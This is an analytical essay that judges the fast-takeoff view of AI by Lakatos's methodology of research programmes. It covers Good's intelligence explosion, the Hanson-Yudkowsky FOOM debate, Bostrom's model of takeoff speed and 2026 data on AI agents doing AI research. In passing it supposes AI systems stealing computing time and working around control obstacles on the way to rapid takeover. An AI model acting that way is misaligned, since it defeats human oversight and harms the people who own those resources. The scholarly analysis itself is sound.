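# The hard core and protective belt of the fast-takeoff view of AI

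## Lakatos's research programmes and the idea of a fast AI takeoff

A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it in a short time. People who expect a fast takeoff argue that designing AI is itself intellectual work, so an AI good enough at it could help build a better AI, which would do the work better still. AI might then surpass human ability before anyone had much time to react. The statistician I. J. Good published the argument in 1965. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended a stronger and more detailed version in 2008.

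AI has changed a great deal since then, and defenders of the view have revised some details while keeping the main idea. Revising a theory after a failure can be good science or evasion, and the two look much alike up close. The philosopher Imre Lakatos developed a way to tell them apart, with Newtonian physics and Marxism among his main examples.

### Why a failed prediction does not say what to give up

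Lakatos (1922–1974) left Hungary after Soviet troops crushed the 1956 uprising, and from 1960 he taught in Karl Popper's department at the London School of Economics. Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would prove it wrong, and that scientists should drop the theory once they make such an observation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos objected that good scientists often don't. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's closest point to the Sun drifts in a way Newton's mechanics could not explain, but they kept Newton's theory until Einstein's appeared.

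The reason is partly a matter of logic. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, taken alone, do not tell anyone what will appear in tonight's sky. To get a prediction out of them an astronomer has to add assumptions about where the planets are, how heavy they are and how fast they move. Write H for the laws, A for the added assumptions and O for the observation that follows from the two together. A failed prediction then gives this argument:

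1. If H and A are both true, then O.
2. O does not happen.
3. So H and A are not both true.

We can't tell from the argument whether H or A is false. The astronomer may have the law of gravity wrong or have overlooked a planet.

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, added a further complication with an imaginary case. Suppose astronomers discover a star that gives off radio waves, with satellites orbiting it, and want to test a theory of gravity on them. The radio observatory at Jodrell Bank supplies a set of positions, and they contradict the theory. But nobody has seen these satellites. The observatory inferred their positions using a second theory, about how radio signals travel and how telescopes pick them up. The astronomers could conclude that their theory of gravity is false, or they could keep it and conclude that they have misunderstood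 their telescope. Lakatos argued that the experiment can show only that the theories involved are inconsistent, so the astronomers still have to choose which to reject.

Because of this, Lakatos thought we should judge research programmes rather than single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core and differ in their auxiliary assumptions. The hard core consists of the claims that the programme's followers decide not to give up when a prediction fails. For the Newtonians, these were the laws of motion and gravitation. The auxiliary assumptions link the core to predictions. Lakatos called them the protective belt because followers revise them, rather than the core, when a prediction fails.

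A claim's place in the core depends on whether the people working on the programme have agreed, openly or in practice, to look for the fault elsewhere first, and not on how well proven the claim is.

Lakatos called the agreement the negative heuristic (a heuristic is a rule of thumb for research). It "forbids us to direct the modus tollens" at the core. Modus tollens is the logician's term for the three-line argument above. A second rule, the positive heuristic, gives followers a rough plan for what to do instead. If a planet strays from the ellipse that Newton's laws predict, for example, a Newtonian looks for another body whose gravity might be pulling on it. Because the plan exists, at least in outline, before the problem appears, a revision that follows it is less arbitrary than an excuse invented afterward.

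This kind of stubbornness has a mixed record. Copernicus's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun implied that nearer stars should shift slightly against farther ones over a year. For nearly three centuries after he published it in 1543, nobody could find the shift. His followers could blame their instruments, and they were right to, because astronomers detected the shift with better telescopes in 1838. The Newtonians who waited for an explanation of Mercury's orbit were just as patient, but their core turned out to be wrong. Lakatos thought that they too had acted reasonably, so on his account it can be rational to protect a core that is false.

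### Progressive and degenerating programmes

If followers may always protect the core, some test must separate Newton's programme from a cleverly defended superstition. In his 1973 talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos asked what distinguishes knowledge from "superstition, ideology or pseudoscience", and proposed judging a programme by what each revision adds.

A programme is progressive if its revisions yield novel predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if its revisions yield no novel predictions, or only false ones. A novel prediction is one not already found in the programme's earlier versions, its rivals or common opinion, so correctly forecasting what everybody already expects does not make a programme progressive.

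Lakatos's favourite example of success was the return of Halley's comet. Edmond Halley had observations of only part of the comet's path, but he used Newton's mechanics to work out its long elliptical orbit, and from that when and where it would reappear. The comet came back as he had predicted, after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who had only noticed comets appearing at regular intervals in old records would have had trouble identifying them as the same comet and could not have matched Halley's precision. A follower of Descartes, whose rival theory held that whirlpools in a fluid carried the planets round the Sun, could not have matched it either. Halley's prediction was therefore novel in the full sense.

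For decline Lakatos turned to Marxism, which he knew from the inside. In the 1940s he had been a committed Stalinist who helped to vet Hungarian university teachers for political reliability, and the regime he had worked for later sent him to a prison camp. Marxists, he said, had made bold predictions:

- The working class would sink into absolute poverty.
- The first socialist revolution would break out in the most industrially developed society.
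- Socialist societies would have no revolutions of their own.
- Socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest with one another.

All four Marxist predictions failed. Living standards rose, the revolution came in backward Russia, people in Berlin, Budapest and Prague rose up or broke with Moscow's line between 1953 and 1968, and Russia and China came into conflict. Marxists explained each failure. For instance, they used a theory of imperialism to explain the rise in living standards. Lakatos complained that they had "cooked up" these explanations "after the event".

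Newtonians also revised their assumptions after failures, so the Marxists did nothing wrong merely by revising theirs. But none of the Marxists' revisions led to a surprising prediction that came true, as the Newtonian prediction of the return of Halley's comet did. According to Lakatos, the Marxist programme stopped making daring predictions after its early ones failed.

Under Lakatos's test, a programme is progressive or degenerating by degree, and its status can change. A degenerating programme may recover if someone finds a revision that predicts well, and Lakatos set no deadline after which its followers must quit. Philosophers disagree over whether he thought followers should ever quit without a better programme to move to. A judgement of the fast-takeoff view made in late 2026 therefore applies only to its condition at that time, and someone applying the same test in 2030 might fairly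 reach a different one.

### Good's argument of 1965

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) makes the argument in a few sentences. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

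The argument is close to true by definition up to the claim about designing better machines. But an explosion also requires each new machine to improve on the last by a large enough margin, generation after generation. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) rewrote the argument in numbered premises and identified this missing assumption. He named it the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thought it was the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising place to attack.

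In his example of how it could fail, one generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the next gains only 5%, the one after that 2.5%, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, but because the gains shrink so quickly, their combined effect (1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 and so on without end) never exceeds about 21% above the starting level. Good's conclusion requires gains that shrink more slowly than this, or not at all, and his definition doesn't guarantee them.

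The argument also doesn't specify speed, so an explosion spread over two centuries would satisfy every step. Chalmers got a fast explosion only by adding the premise that machines beyond the human level will run on hardware much faster than the brain. Even then, he stipulated only that each stage would follow the last within decades, though he thought "within years" a reasonable guess.

Good also made forecasts, which were not part of his argument. He thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could get ultraintelligence at double the cost. Chalmers reports that Good also expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. That forecast was wrong, which counts against Good's sense of timing but does little to weaken his argument, since the argument contains no dates. This is a small example of the pattern Lakatos described, in which a prediction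 fails and defenders blame an auxiliary assumption and keep the central claim.

### FOOM and the debate of 2008

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about the idea in a long series of blog posts, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. Yudkowsky's institute later collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay on a related dispute, compares the debate's standing among transhumanists, who hope to see technology transform the human condition, to that of the Scopes trial.

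Hanson began by trying to identify where he and Yudkowsky disagreed. Both men thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed about how likely it was that a single AI, written directly by programmers, would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. When Hanson asked for the reasoning behind the higher figure, Yudkowsky replied that the basic idea was Good's.

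On 1 December Yudkowsky defined "AI go FOOM" as "a fast, local increase in capability", which he thought likely at some point in the development of AI. "Fast" meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The resulting AI would be "way the hell smarter than anything else around" and could deliver in short periods advances that would take humans decades, probably including full-scale molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules). "Local" meant that one AI would make this gain by itself. Hanson disputed this part. Yudkowsky noted that most other critics objected to "fast" instead.

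FOOM adds a timescale and a place to Good's intelligence explosion, which requires more assumptions. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his general picture of intelligence would not produce numbers. He wrote that it could support a statement such as "Things should speed up here", but not one about how far the doubling time would fall. In Lakatos's terms, the hard core predicts very little on its own, just as Newton's laws predict very little without a list of planets.

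Ten days after giving the definition, Yudkowsky loosened it. In a summary of his positions, he wrote that the "core argument does not require one-week speed" and would still hold if FOOM took two years. He still thought a quick one likely. But he had openly said which part of his view he would give up before anything forced him to, which is much more respectable than making an excuse after the event. The looser claim is harder to test, however, because people with quite different theories might also expect two years of rapid progress in AI.

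Writers have not used the word "fast" consistently since then. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "fast takeoff" for a transition of minutes to days and called one of months or years "moderate", according to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to his book *Superintelligence*. By that standard, Yudkowsky's two-year FOOM would be a moderate takeoff. Two people can agree that takeoff will be fast and still differ by a factor of a hundred or more about how long it will take, so the label means little unless the author also gives a figure.

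### Six claims to examine

The fast-takeoff view consists of roughly the six claims below. The first two are candidates for the hard core and the other four for the protective belt.

1. Once AI can do the work of improving AI, each improvement makes it better at that work.
2. Greater intelligence keeps bringing large gains in what an AI can do, well beyond the human level.
3. When the necessary software arrives, the world will already contain far more computing power than one such AI needs.
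4. A shortage of computing power for experiments and training will not hold AI researchers back, however many of them there are.
5. Progress speeds up sharply once AI passes a point near human ability.
6. One project, working in secret, makes the leap and keeps the gains from spreading to its rivals.

The list is a reconstruction that no defender of fast takeoff has endorsed. Most of the claims appear in some form in the 2008 debate, but nobody there sorted them into a core and a belt, and a defender could reasonably object to this sorting.

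Several of the claims begin with a condition ("once", "when"), which makes it easy to mistake a claim that has failed for one that has not yet been tested. Suppose a landlord tells a new tenant that the alarm will ring if the kitchen fills with smoke. If a year passes without smoke, the claim is untriggered, meaning its condition has not yet occurred, and the alarm's silence is no evidence against it. If the tenant burns a pan of onions and the alarm stays silent while smoke fills the kitchen, the claim is refuted.

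The tenant who never cooks has no grounds for trusting the alarm either. Similarly, if a claim's conditions have never been met, the fact that it hasn't failed is not evidence for it. Some cases are less clear. If the toaster gives off a thin haze and the alarm stays silent, the landlord may be right to say that this was hardly smoke. If he says it again after the onions, it has become an excuse, and the tenant should have asked at the start how much smoke he meant.

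Claim 1 has this form. In 2008 Yudkowsky was describing an AI more sophisticated than any that then existed, so ordinary progress that year could not refute him. The toaster problem arises once AI systems do part of the work of AI research and people do the rest, because defenders then need to say how large the AI's share must be for the claim to apply. Defenders who name that share beforehand have made a prediction that can fail, but if they choose it only after seeing how fast progress went, they are doing what Lakatos accused the Marxists of doing.

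## How to tell a core claim from a revisable one

Putting a claim in the hard core shields it from refutation. Defenders of the fast-takeoff view therefore have a reason to keep the core small and call every failed claim revisable, while critics have a reason to do the opposite. Lakatos gave no procedure for deciding which claims belong in the core. In *Imre Lakatos: A Critical Appraisal*, Leslie Allan (2016) argues that anyone who reconstructs a core needs fairly clear rules about what to include, since the choice is otherwise arbitrary, but admits to having none to suggest.

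We can at least ask three questions about a claim:

- Deletion: does a fast takeoff still follow without it?
- Conduct: when predictions failed, did defenders give it up or look for the fault elsewhere?
- Avowal: do defenders themselves call it essential?

The answers can differ, because the first depends on logic, the second on behaviour and the third on testimony.

### Deletion, conduct and avowal

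Removing a claim to see whether the argument still works can reveal core claims that nobody wrote down. Good's argument fails without the proportionality thesis, which he never stated and Chalmers had to supply. Good's forecast for 2000 is revisable, because the argument is just as strong without it.

Whether a claim is core depends on which conclusion we mean. If we drop the claim that the gain is local, we must also give up FOOM, which Yudkowsky defined as a local gain, but there could still be a fast takeoff in which a dozen firms rise together.

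Deletion can also mislead when either of two claims is enough to support the conclusion. For example, a sudden rise in AI ability might come from software that improves itself, or from running many copies of an AI on a stock of idle computers. An argument that uses both claims may survive the loss of either one, which makes each look revisable, but fail if it loses both. It is therefore worth deleting claims in pairs as well as one at a time.

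The conduct test is the closest to Lakatos's own definition of the core as what followers refuse to give up. In a story Lakatos used in his lectures, a planet strays from the path that Newton's theory predicts. The Newtonian proposes that a small unseen planet is pulling on it, and plans a bigger telescope to look for that planet. When the telescope shows nothing, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the small planet, and sends up a satellite to look for the cloud. When the satellite finds no cloud, he questions its instruments. He never questions the law of gravitation, so we know it is in his core whether or not he says so.

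Followers of a research programme may even correct data that contradict it. Lakatos recounts in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* that Newton visited John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, in September 1694. Some of Flamsteed's data contradicted Newton's theory of the Moon. Newton told him exactly how to reinterpret them, and Flamsteed did so with growing resentment. Someone who expects a secret project to build the first superhuman AI could similarly point out that public rankings of AI projects leave out secret ones.

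Defenders' behavior reveals little about a claim that has never been tested, because they have had no occasion to abandon it. Abandoning a claim is also not always a retreat. Newton first worked out his system for a single point-like planet going round a fixed Sun. This model violated his own third law of motion, which requires the planet to pull on the Sun too, so he replaced it without waiting for an observation to contradict it. Lakatos thought that Newton must have known from the start that his first models were false, and roughly what would replace them.

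Defenders' own statements about which claims are essential are the easiest evidence to find, but defenders can easily adjust them to suit events. Lakatos summed up Popper's idea of intellectual honesty as specifying precisely the conditions under which one would give up one's position. A statement about what is essential comes close to this standard only if the author makes it before a prediction fails, as Yudkowsky did when he loosened his one-week figure in 2008.

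The tests give different results for Marx's claim that workers would grow poorer. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, points out that Marx could not predict the revolution without it, so the claim is essential by the deletion test. But Marxists gave it up when living standards rose, so it was revisable by the conduct test. According to Dorling, they came to prefer talking about a vaguer concept, "power".

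When followers of a view drop a claim that their argument depends on, they have to find another argument for the conclusion or admit that they no longer have one. Defenders of fast takeoff who now treat recursive self-improvement as less central face the same choice, because Good's argument depends on it.

### How a failed prediction spreads blame

Philosophers call the question of which hypothesis to blame for a failed prediction Duhem's problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. In 1979 Jon Dorling proposed to answer it with probabilities. His approach is Bayesian, meaning that it treats a belief as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true) and revises the number by a fixed rule when evidence arrives. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rule is:

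new odds on H = old odds on H × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

The odds on H are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. E counts against H if E is more likely when H is false than when H is true.

Dorling's main case was the Moon, which appears to speed up slightly over the centuries. Laplace derived the effect from Newton's theory, and scientists hailed a triumph. Then Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics. Once he had corrected it, the theory no longer matched the observations, but scientists treated this as a minor embarrassment. They blamed an auxiliary assumption, that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too weak to matter. (If the Earth is slowing down, it makes a poor clock, and the Moon seems to run fast against it.)

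Dorling put a typical scientist's confidence at 0.9 in Newton's theory and 0.6 in the auxiliary. The calculation also depends on how well rival theories would have predicted the effect, and he estimated that only about 2% of a scientist's belief in those rivals would have gone to ones that could produce it. On these figures, confidence in Newton's theory falls to 0.897, while confidence in the auxiliary falls to 0.003. In the abstract of his 1979 paper (listed on PhilArchive), Dorling concluded that a failed prediction can leave scientists almost as sure of the core as before.

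Newton's theory was protected because its serious rivals couldn't explain the Moon's motion either, not because scientists trusted it more to begin with. Dorling checked this by reversing the starting probabilities, giving the theory 0.6 and the auxiliary 0.9. The auxiliary still lost far more, falling to 0.067 while the theory fell only to 0.56. Marx's theory lacked this protection because nearly every rival theory led people to expect living standards to rise.

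### An illustrative example from AI

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Let H be the core of the fast-takeoff view, and let A be the auxiliary claim that a small project with little computing power achieves takeoff first. The evidence E is that large firms with vast computing power lead. A small project might still overtake them, so E doesn't strictly contradict A. Even someone who accepts both H and A should therefore give E a small chance.

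Ann and Ben each start with a confidence of 0.5 in H and 0.5 in A. Ann holds the two beliefs on separate grounds. Ben inferred A from H, reasoning that if AI can improve itself, clever software will matter more than hardware, and so a small team can win. He therefore thinks H and A are probably both true or both false.

| | Chance of E | Ann's starting belief | Ben's starting belief |
|---|---|---|---|
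| H and A both true | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| H true, A false | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| H false, A true | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| H and A both false | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Ann updates by multiplying each starting belief by the chance of E in the same row, then dividing each product by their total. The products are 0.0125, 0.15, 0.025 and 0.175, which add up to 0.3625. The products for the two rows in which H is true add up to 0.1625, so her new confidence in H is 0.1625 / 0.3625, or about 0.45. Her confidence in A falls to about 0.10.

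Ben's products are 0.02, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.28, which add up to 0.37. His confidence in H falls to 0.08 / 0.37, or about 0.22, and his confidence in A to about 0.08.

Ann and Ben started equally sure of each claim and saw the same evidence. Ann can reasonably say that a detail has failed and the core is nearly as credible as before. Ben can't, because he had treated A as a likely consequence of H, so A's failure counts against H. Being sure of A would not alone have caused this damage, since even if Ann had started with 0.8 for A, still on grounds unconnected with H, her confidence in H would have fallen only to 0.42. As a rule, a core escapes serious damage only if its followers had not inferred the failed auxiliary from it.

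Once the large firms lead, Ben will be tempted to remember his beliefs as having been like Ann's. One check is to ask how much a small project's lead would have raised his confidence in H. If E had turned out false, Ann's confidence would have risen to only 0.53, but Ben's would have risen to 0.67. Anyone who would have treated a small project's lead as a vindication of fast takeoff was reasoning like Ben, and should now lower their confidence in H as much as Ben should.

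Lakatos called a related difficulty the tacking paradox. A programme could appear to progress if its followers merely tacked unconnected predictions on to the theory and some came true. He replied that a new assertion must be connected to the old ones by more than the word "and". A defender who now describes the small-project claim as unconnected to the core gives up any credit it might have brought.

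Dorling also found cases in which a prediction fails but the theory still gains support. The Einstein–de Haas experiment tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The result differed from the prediction by a factor of two, and nobody could find the cause. Physicists still took it as strong support, because without such currents they had no reason to expect a result even close to that. Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the missing factor. Someone who wrongly expected a small project to lead might likewise have been right about something that sceptics did not foresee. Ann and Ben should count that as further evidence.

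Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, doubts that such calculations solve anything. She compares them to homework problems in which the student already knows the answer and has to find the probabilities that produce it. Reversing the two starting figures doesn't shift the blame to Newton's theory, as Dorling found, but reversing all the figures does. The probability of E if H is false is especially hard to justify, since it has to cover alternatives to H that nobody has thought of.

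In Mayo's view, scientists accept an excuse only when there is positive evidence for it, and they test the auxiliary separately, without relying on their confidence in the main theory. For the Moon, this would mean evidence about tidal friction itself. For A, it would mean finding out how far good ideas can make up for a shortage of compute, regardless of one's view of fast takeoff.

Bayesians disagree about how much Dorling achieved. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, quoted in Mayo's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), hold that Bayes's theorem answers the questions Lakatos left open. Hartmann (2024), who also defends Bayesian methods, doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos. Lakatos advised trying to replace one hypothesis, then the other, then perhaps both, and keeping the combination that yields the most new predictions that come true.

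The table suggests checking in the old texts whether an author argued for the failed claim from the core or on separate grounds. Mayo is right that the table doesn't show how likely a fast takeoff is, and other numbers would make Ben's loss larger or smaller.

### Whether research programmes have fixed cores

All this assumes there is a core to protect. A sceptic may object that people wait to see which claims survive and then call those the core.

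Lakatos conceded part of the point, writing in a footnote that a core does not "emerge fully armed like Athene from the head of Zeus" but develops through a long process of trial and error. Allan reports that Lakatos also admitted that historians can reconstruct a core only with hindsight, and that the philosopher Paul Feyerabend pressed him hard on this. Scientists also seldom write out all their premises. Lakatos compared refutation to an arrow whose target is "shaped while the arrow is already in the air".

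Hindsight can harmlessly make explicit what people were already relying on, but it does harm when it sorts claims by whether they failed. If someone moves the small-project claim into the belt because large firms now lead, and then says the core has survived, they have made its survival true by definition. The best safeguard is to use texts written before the failure. The deletion test also helps, because whether a conclusion follows from its premises does not depend on what happened later.

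Other critics deny that cores rest on a decision. According to Allan, Musgrave (1976) argued in *Method or Madness?* that not all Newtonians, Lakatos's favourite example, had declared their core irrefutable. Some proposed changing the mathematical form of the law of gravitation when observations did not fit it. The tests therefore give different results even for this law, because some Newtonians were willing to revise its form although their system could not predict the planets' paths without it.

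Allan accepts Musgrave's objection and suggests another reason why the law lasted. Newtonians had a geometric explanation for why gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Whatever spreads out evenly from a point covers a sphere whose surface grows with the square of the distance. Light and radiant heat weaken in the same way, and physicists later found the same pattern in electric and magnetic forces. Anyone who altered the law to fit a single observation would have lost this explanation. If Allan is right, followers can have good reasons for protecting a claim and can state them. Defenders of fast takeoff should likewise be able to say what else they could no longer explain if they gave up a claim they protect.

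In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan replaced Lakatos's research programmes with looser "research traditions". For Lakatos, as Godfrey-Smith (2020) puts it, the hard core never changes. In Laudan's traditions, according to lecture notes from NYU, ideas can move in and out of the core, and a theory can leave one tradition and join another. One example in the notes is Sadi Carnot's 1824 theory of heat engines, which treated heat as a substance, by analogy with water. Physicists later dropped the idea that heat is a substance but kept much of the theory.

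Lakatos allowed that followers might have to abandon a core once their programme stopped anticipating new facts. He would say they had then left the programme, whereas Laudan could say their tradition had changed. If defenders of fast takeoff replaced one central claim with another, a follower of Lakatos would judge the result as a new programme, without the old one's successes, while a follower of Laudan would still count the old failures against it. Neither would let the defenders keep the successes and drop the failures. A defender who says in 2026 that the core is untouched should be able to point to a claim in the texts of 2008 that defenders still make and critics still reject.

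## First candidate for the core: AI that improves AI

To improve an AI model, researchers think of a change, write code to test it, run the experiment and interpret the result. If the change helped, they build it into the next model. Nearly all of this is done at a computer, and AI systems have become good at such work. When an AI system takes over part of it, the next model may arrive sooner or turn out better. That model can take over a larger part of the research on its successor, and so on. Writers on AI call this loop recursive self-improvement, and Good's argument depends on it.

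The term "self-improvement" can mislead, because the AI system usually helps to build a later system rather than altering itself. The loop requires only that AI systems get better at improving AI.

A loop can also run forever and produce little total improvement, as in Chalmers's example where each gain is half the previous one. Anyone who expects an explosion therefore has to say how much each round of improvement contributes to the next.

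### Chain reactions and recalcitrance

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment and explained it by analogy with the first nuclear reactor. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to at the next step. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

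Suppose that each improvement to an AI lets it find k more. If people make one improvement by hand, the total is 1 + k + k² + …. With k = 0.5 the total is 2, and with k = 0.9 it is 10, so even a fairly productive loop eventually stops. With k = 1.1 the total grows without limit, and the fiftieth round alone adds about 117 improvements.

The reactor also shows why k alone doesn't determine how fast a reaction grows. On 2 December 1942, at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi had a neutron-absorbing rod pulled out of the pile until k reached 1.0006. The neutron count then doubled every two minutes, and Fermi shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, released as fragments of split atoms broke down further. Without these late neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone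 had given a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

An AI can improve almost immediately by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing time on other people's computers, but it has to wait years for gains that need new chip factories. Yudkowsky expected an explosion only if the quick gains could keep self-improvement going without the slow ones. He contrasted this with a "fizzle", in which each gain takes exponentially more effort than the last, and a "combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. He attributed roughly the combustion view to Hanson.

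Yudkowsky offered Fermi's nuclear pile as a simple illustration, not as evidence. He added that uranium bricks don't push a control rod back out, whereas an AI may look for ways around an obstacle. Fermi also understood uranium well enough to calculate k, the pile's neutron multiplication factor, in advance. Nobody in 2013 understood intelligence well enough to do the same for AI, and this is still true.

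Bostrom's version has time built in. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he wrote the speed at which a system's intelligence grows as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, whoever supplies it. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance is constant and people supply all the effort at a steady rate, intelligence grows linearly. Once the AI supplies the effort, effort rises with intelligence, so growth becomes exponential. But if the easy ideas run out and recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and growth is linear again. If recalcitrance falls instead, growth is faster than exponential, and in the model intelligence becomes infinite on a definite date. In practice, something the model leaves out would have to limit growth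 first.

Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system's own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's work does. This helps with the toaster problem, in which defenders must say how large AI's share of AI research has to be before they expect the loop to take off. Bostrom's answer amounts to more than half. He gave it long before AI did a measurable share of AI research, so he can't have picked it to fit the data.

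Neither k nor the ratio predicts anything without numerical values. Researchers have since tried to use historical data to estimate a quantity closely related to both, the returns to software research.

### Whether the view needs the loop

Yudkowsky later said that most of his argument for FOOM in the 2008 debate was about self-improvement. In 2013 he still called returns on cognitive reinvestment the key issue. Based on these texts, recursive self-improvement belonged to the core of the fast-takeoff view.

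AI then improved quickly without recursive self-improvement. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Earlier versions had learned partly from records of expert games. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, learned by playing against itself, and passed the best human players after three days. It was also simpler, with one neural network instead of two.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view. Hanson had expected AI to depend on a large stock of human knowledge and on specialized parts from many companies, but one firm's program discarded centuries of Go theory and played better as a result. Within about two years, computers had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far out of any professional's reach. Yudkowsky wrote that this showed "you don't even need self-improvement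 to get things that look like FOOM".

AlphaGo Zero had a kind of feedback loop, since a stronger player produces better games to learn from. But the program only got better at Go, not at designing Go programs. DeepMind's engineers wrote the learning procedure, and it stayed the same throughout training.

Go is an easy case for fast learning because the rules never change, every game has a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games against itself. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but he pointed out that people had taken centuries to learn the game. The result fits his view better than Hanson's, but he can't claim it as a successful forecast, because he admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its gains.

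By 2021 Yudkowsky found it plausible that developers could reach human level or somewhat beyond just by giving a system more computing power, without the self-improvement he had once thought necessary. He inferred that AI might stay at an interesting but not superintelligent level for a while before any FOOM began, which made his view less dramatic.

In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Nate Soares, then the head of Yudkowsky's institute, and his colleague Rob Bensinger responded to critics who asked why the institute had talked so much about recursion. They wrote that in 2008 many people thought AI could never far surpass humans, or that growth would carry on as usual if it did, and that recursion was a good argument against both views. They still considered the argument correct. But its "weighty conclusion", they wrote, was that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly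 leave humans far behind, and they thought this could happen before an AI did much to improve itself.

A commenter objected that this made recursion sound like a debating point. The institute, then called the Singularity Institute, had actually planned to build a "seed AI", a small, clean program that would understand its own code and take over improving it. Soares and Bensinger had written that a seed AI was probably Yudkowsky's top guess before neural networks came to dominate the field. In the comments, Soares also acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky might have conflated different thresholds. An AI might become dangerous when it can improve itself, or when it acquires whatever separates humans from chimpanzees, and the two need not happen at the same time.

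Did this move recursion from the core to the belt? I think it helps to split the claim in two:

- An AI that is good enough at AI research can improve AI, and each improvement makes it better at doing so.
- This loop is what carries AI from below the human level to far above it.

Yudkowsky and Soares never gave up the claim that AI can improve AI, but after the field found another route, they dropped the claim that this self-improvement must be what carries AI past the human level. By the conduct test, the first claim is still in the hard core and the second has moved to the protective belt.

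The deletion test suggests that recursion is hard to treat as optional, because it was the main reason for the fast-takeoff view's conclusion that smart AI will leave humans behind "rapidly". A defender who drops recursion needs another reason to expect speed. Soares pointed to the jump from chimpanzees to humans, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has described a takeoff that relies on spare hardware and needs no recursion. But these are different arguments with different weak points, and whether they succeed has little bearing on whether Good's does.

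The demotion should also have come with some loss of confidence, which the 2022 essay only partly acknowledged. If a small program had reached human level in 2015 by rewriting its own code, defenders would surely have called it a vindication. As with Ben and the small project, they should therefore be somewhat less confident because it didn't happen. Soares and Bensinger conceded that they had been slow to see how far neural networks would go. They conceded nothing on recursion because, they said, AI had surpassed people at Go by even simpler means than they had argued for. This answers people who thought machines could not far surpass humans, but not those who accept that machines can and doubt that they will do it quickly in all domains.

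### How much AI research AI does

AI companies now do part of their research with agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. The condition in claim 1 is therefore no longer hypothetical, and two of the largest companies have begun to publish measurements.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the figure when it came out in September. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this share as one of three things the public should be able to track, along with how well people oversee AI agents and where the computing power goes.

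A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast. But the figure depends on what counts as leading a piece of work, Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind it, and Claude led under human supervision. Taken at face value, 26% is about halfway to Bostrom's crossover. But Bostrom measured effort by how much it contributes to better AI, and a quarter of the work might contribute much more or much less than a quarter of the progress.

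In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the humans' total working time. The company also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

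OpenAI had another AI system review records of researchers' requests and judge whether the agents succeeded. It sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably need and left out cases where the outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people often had to step in. In more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, a person intervened at least once.

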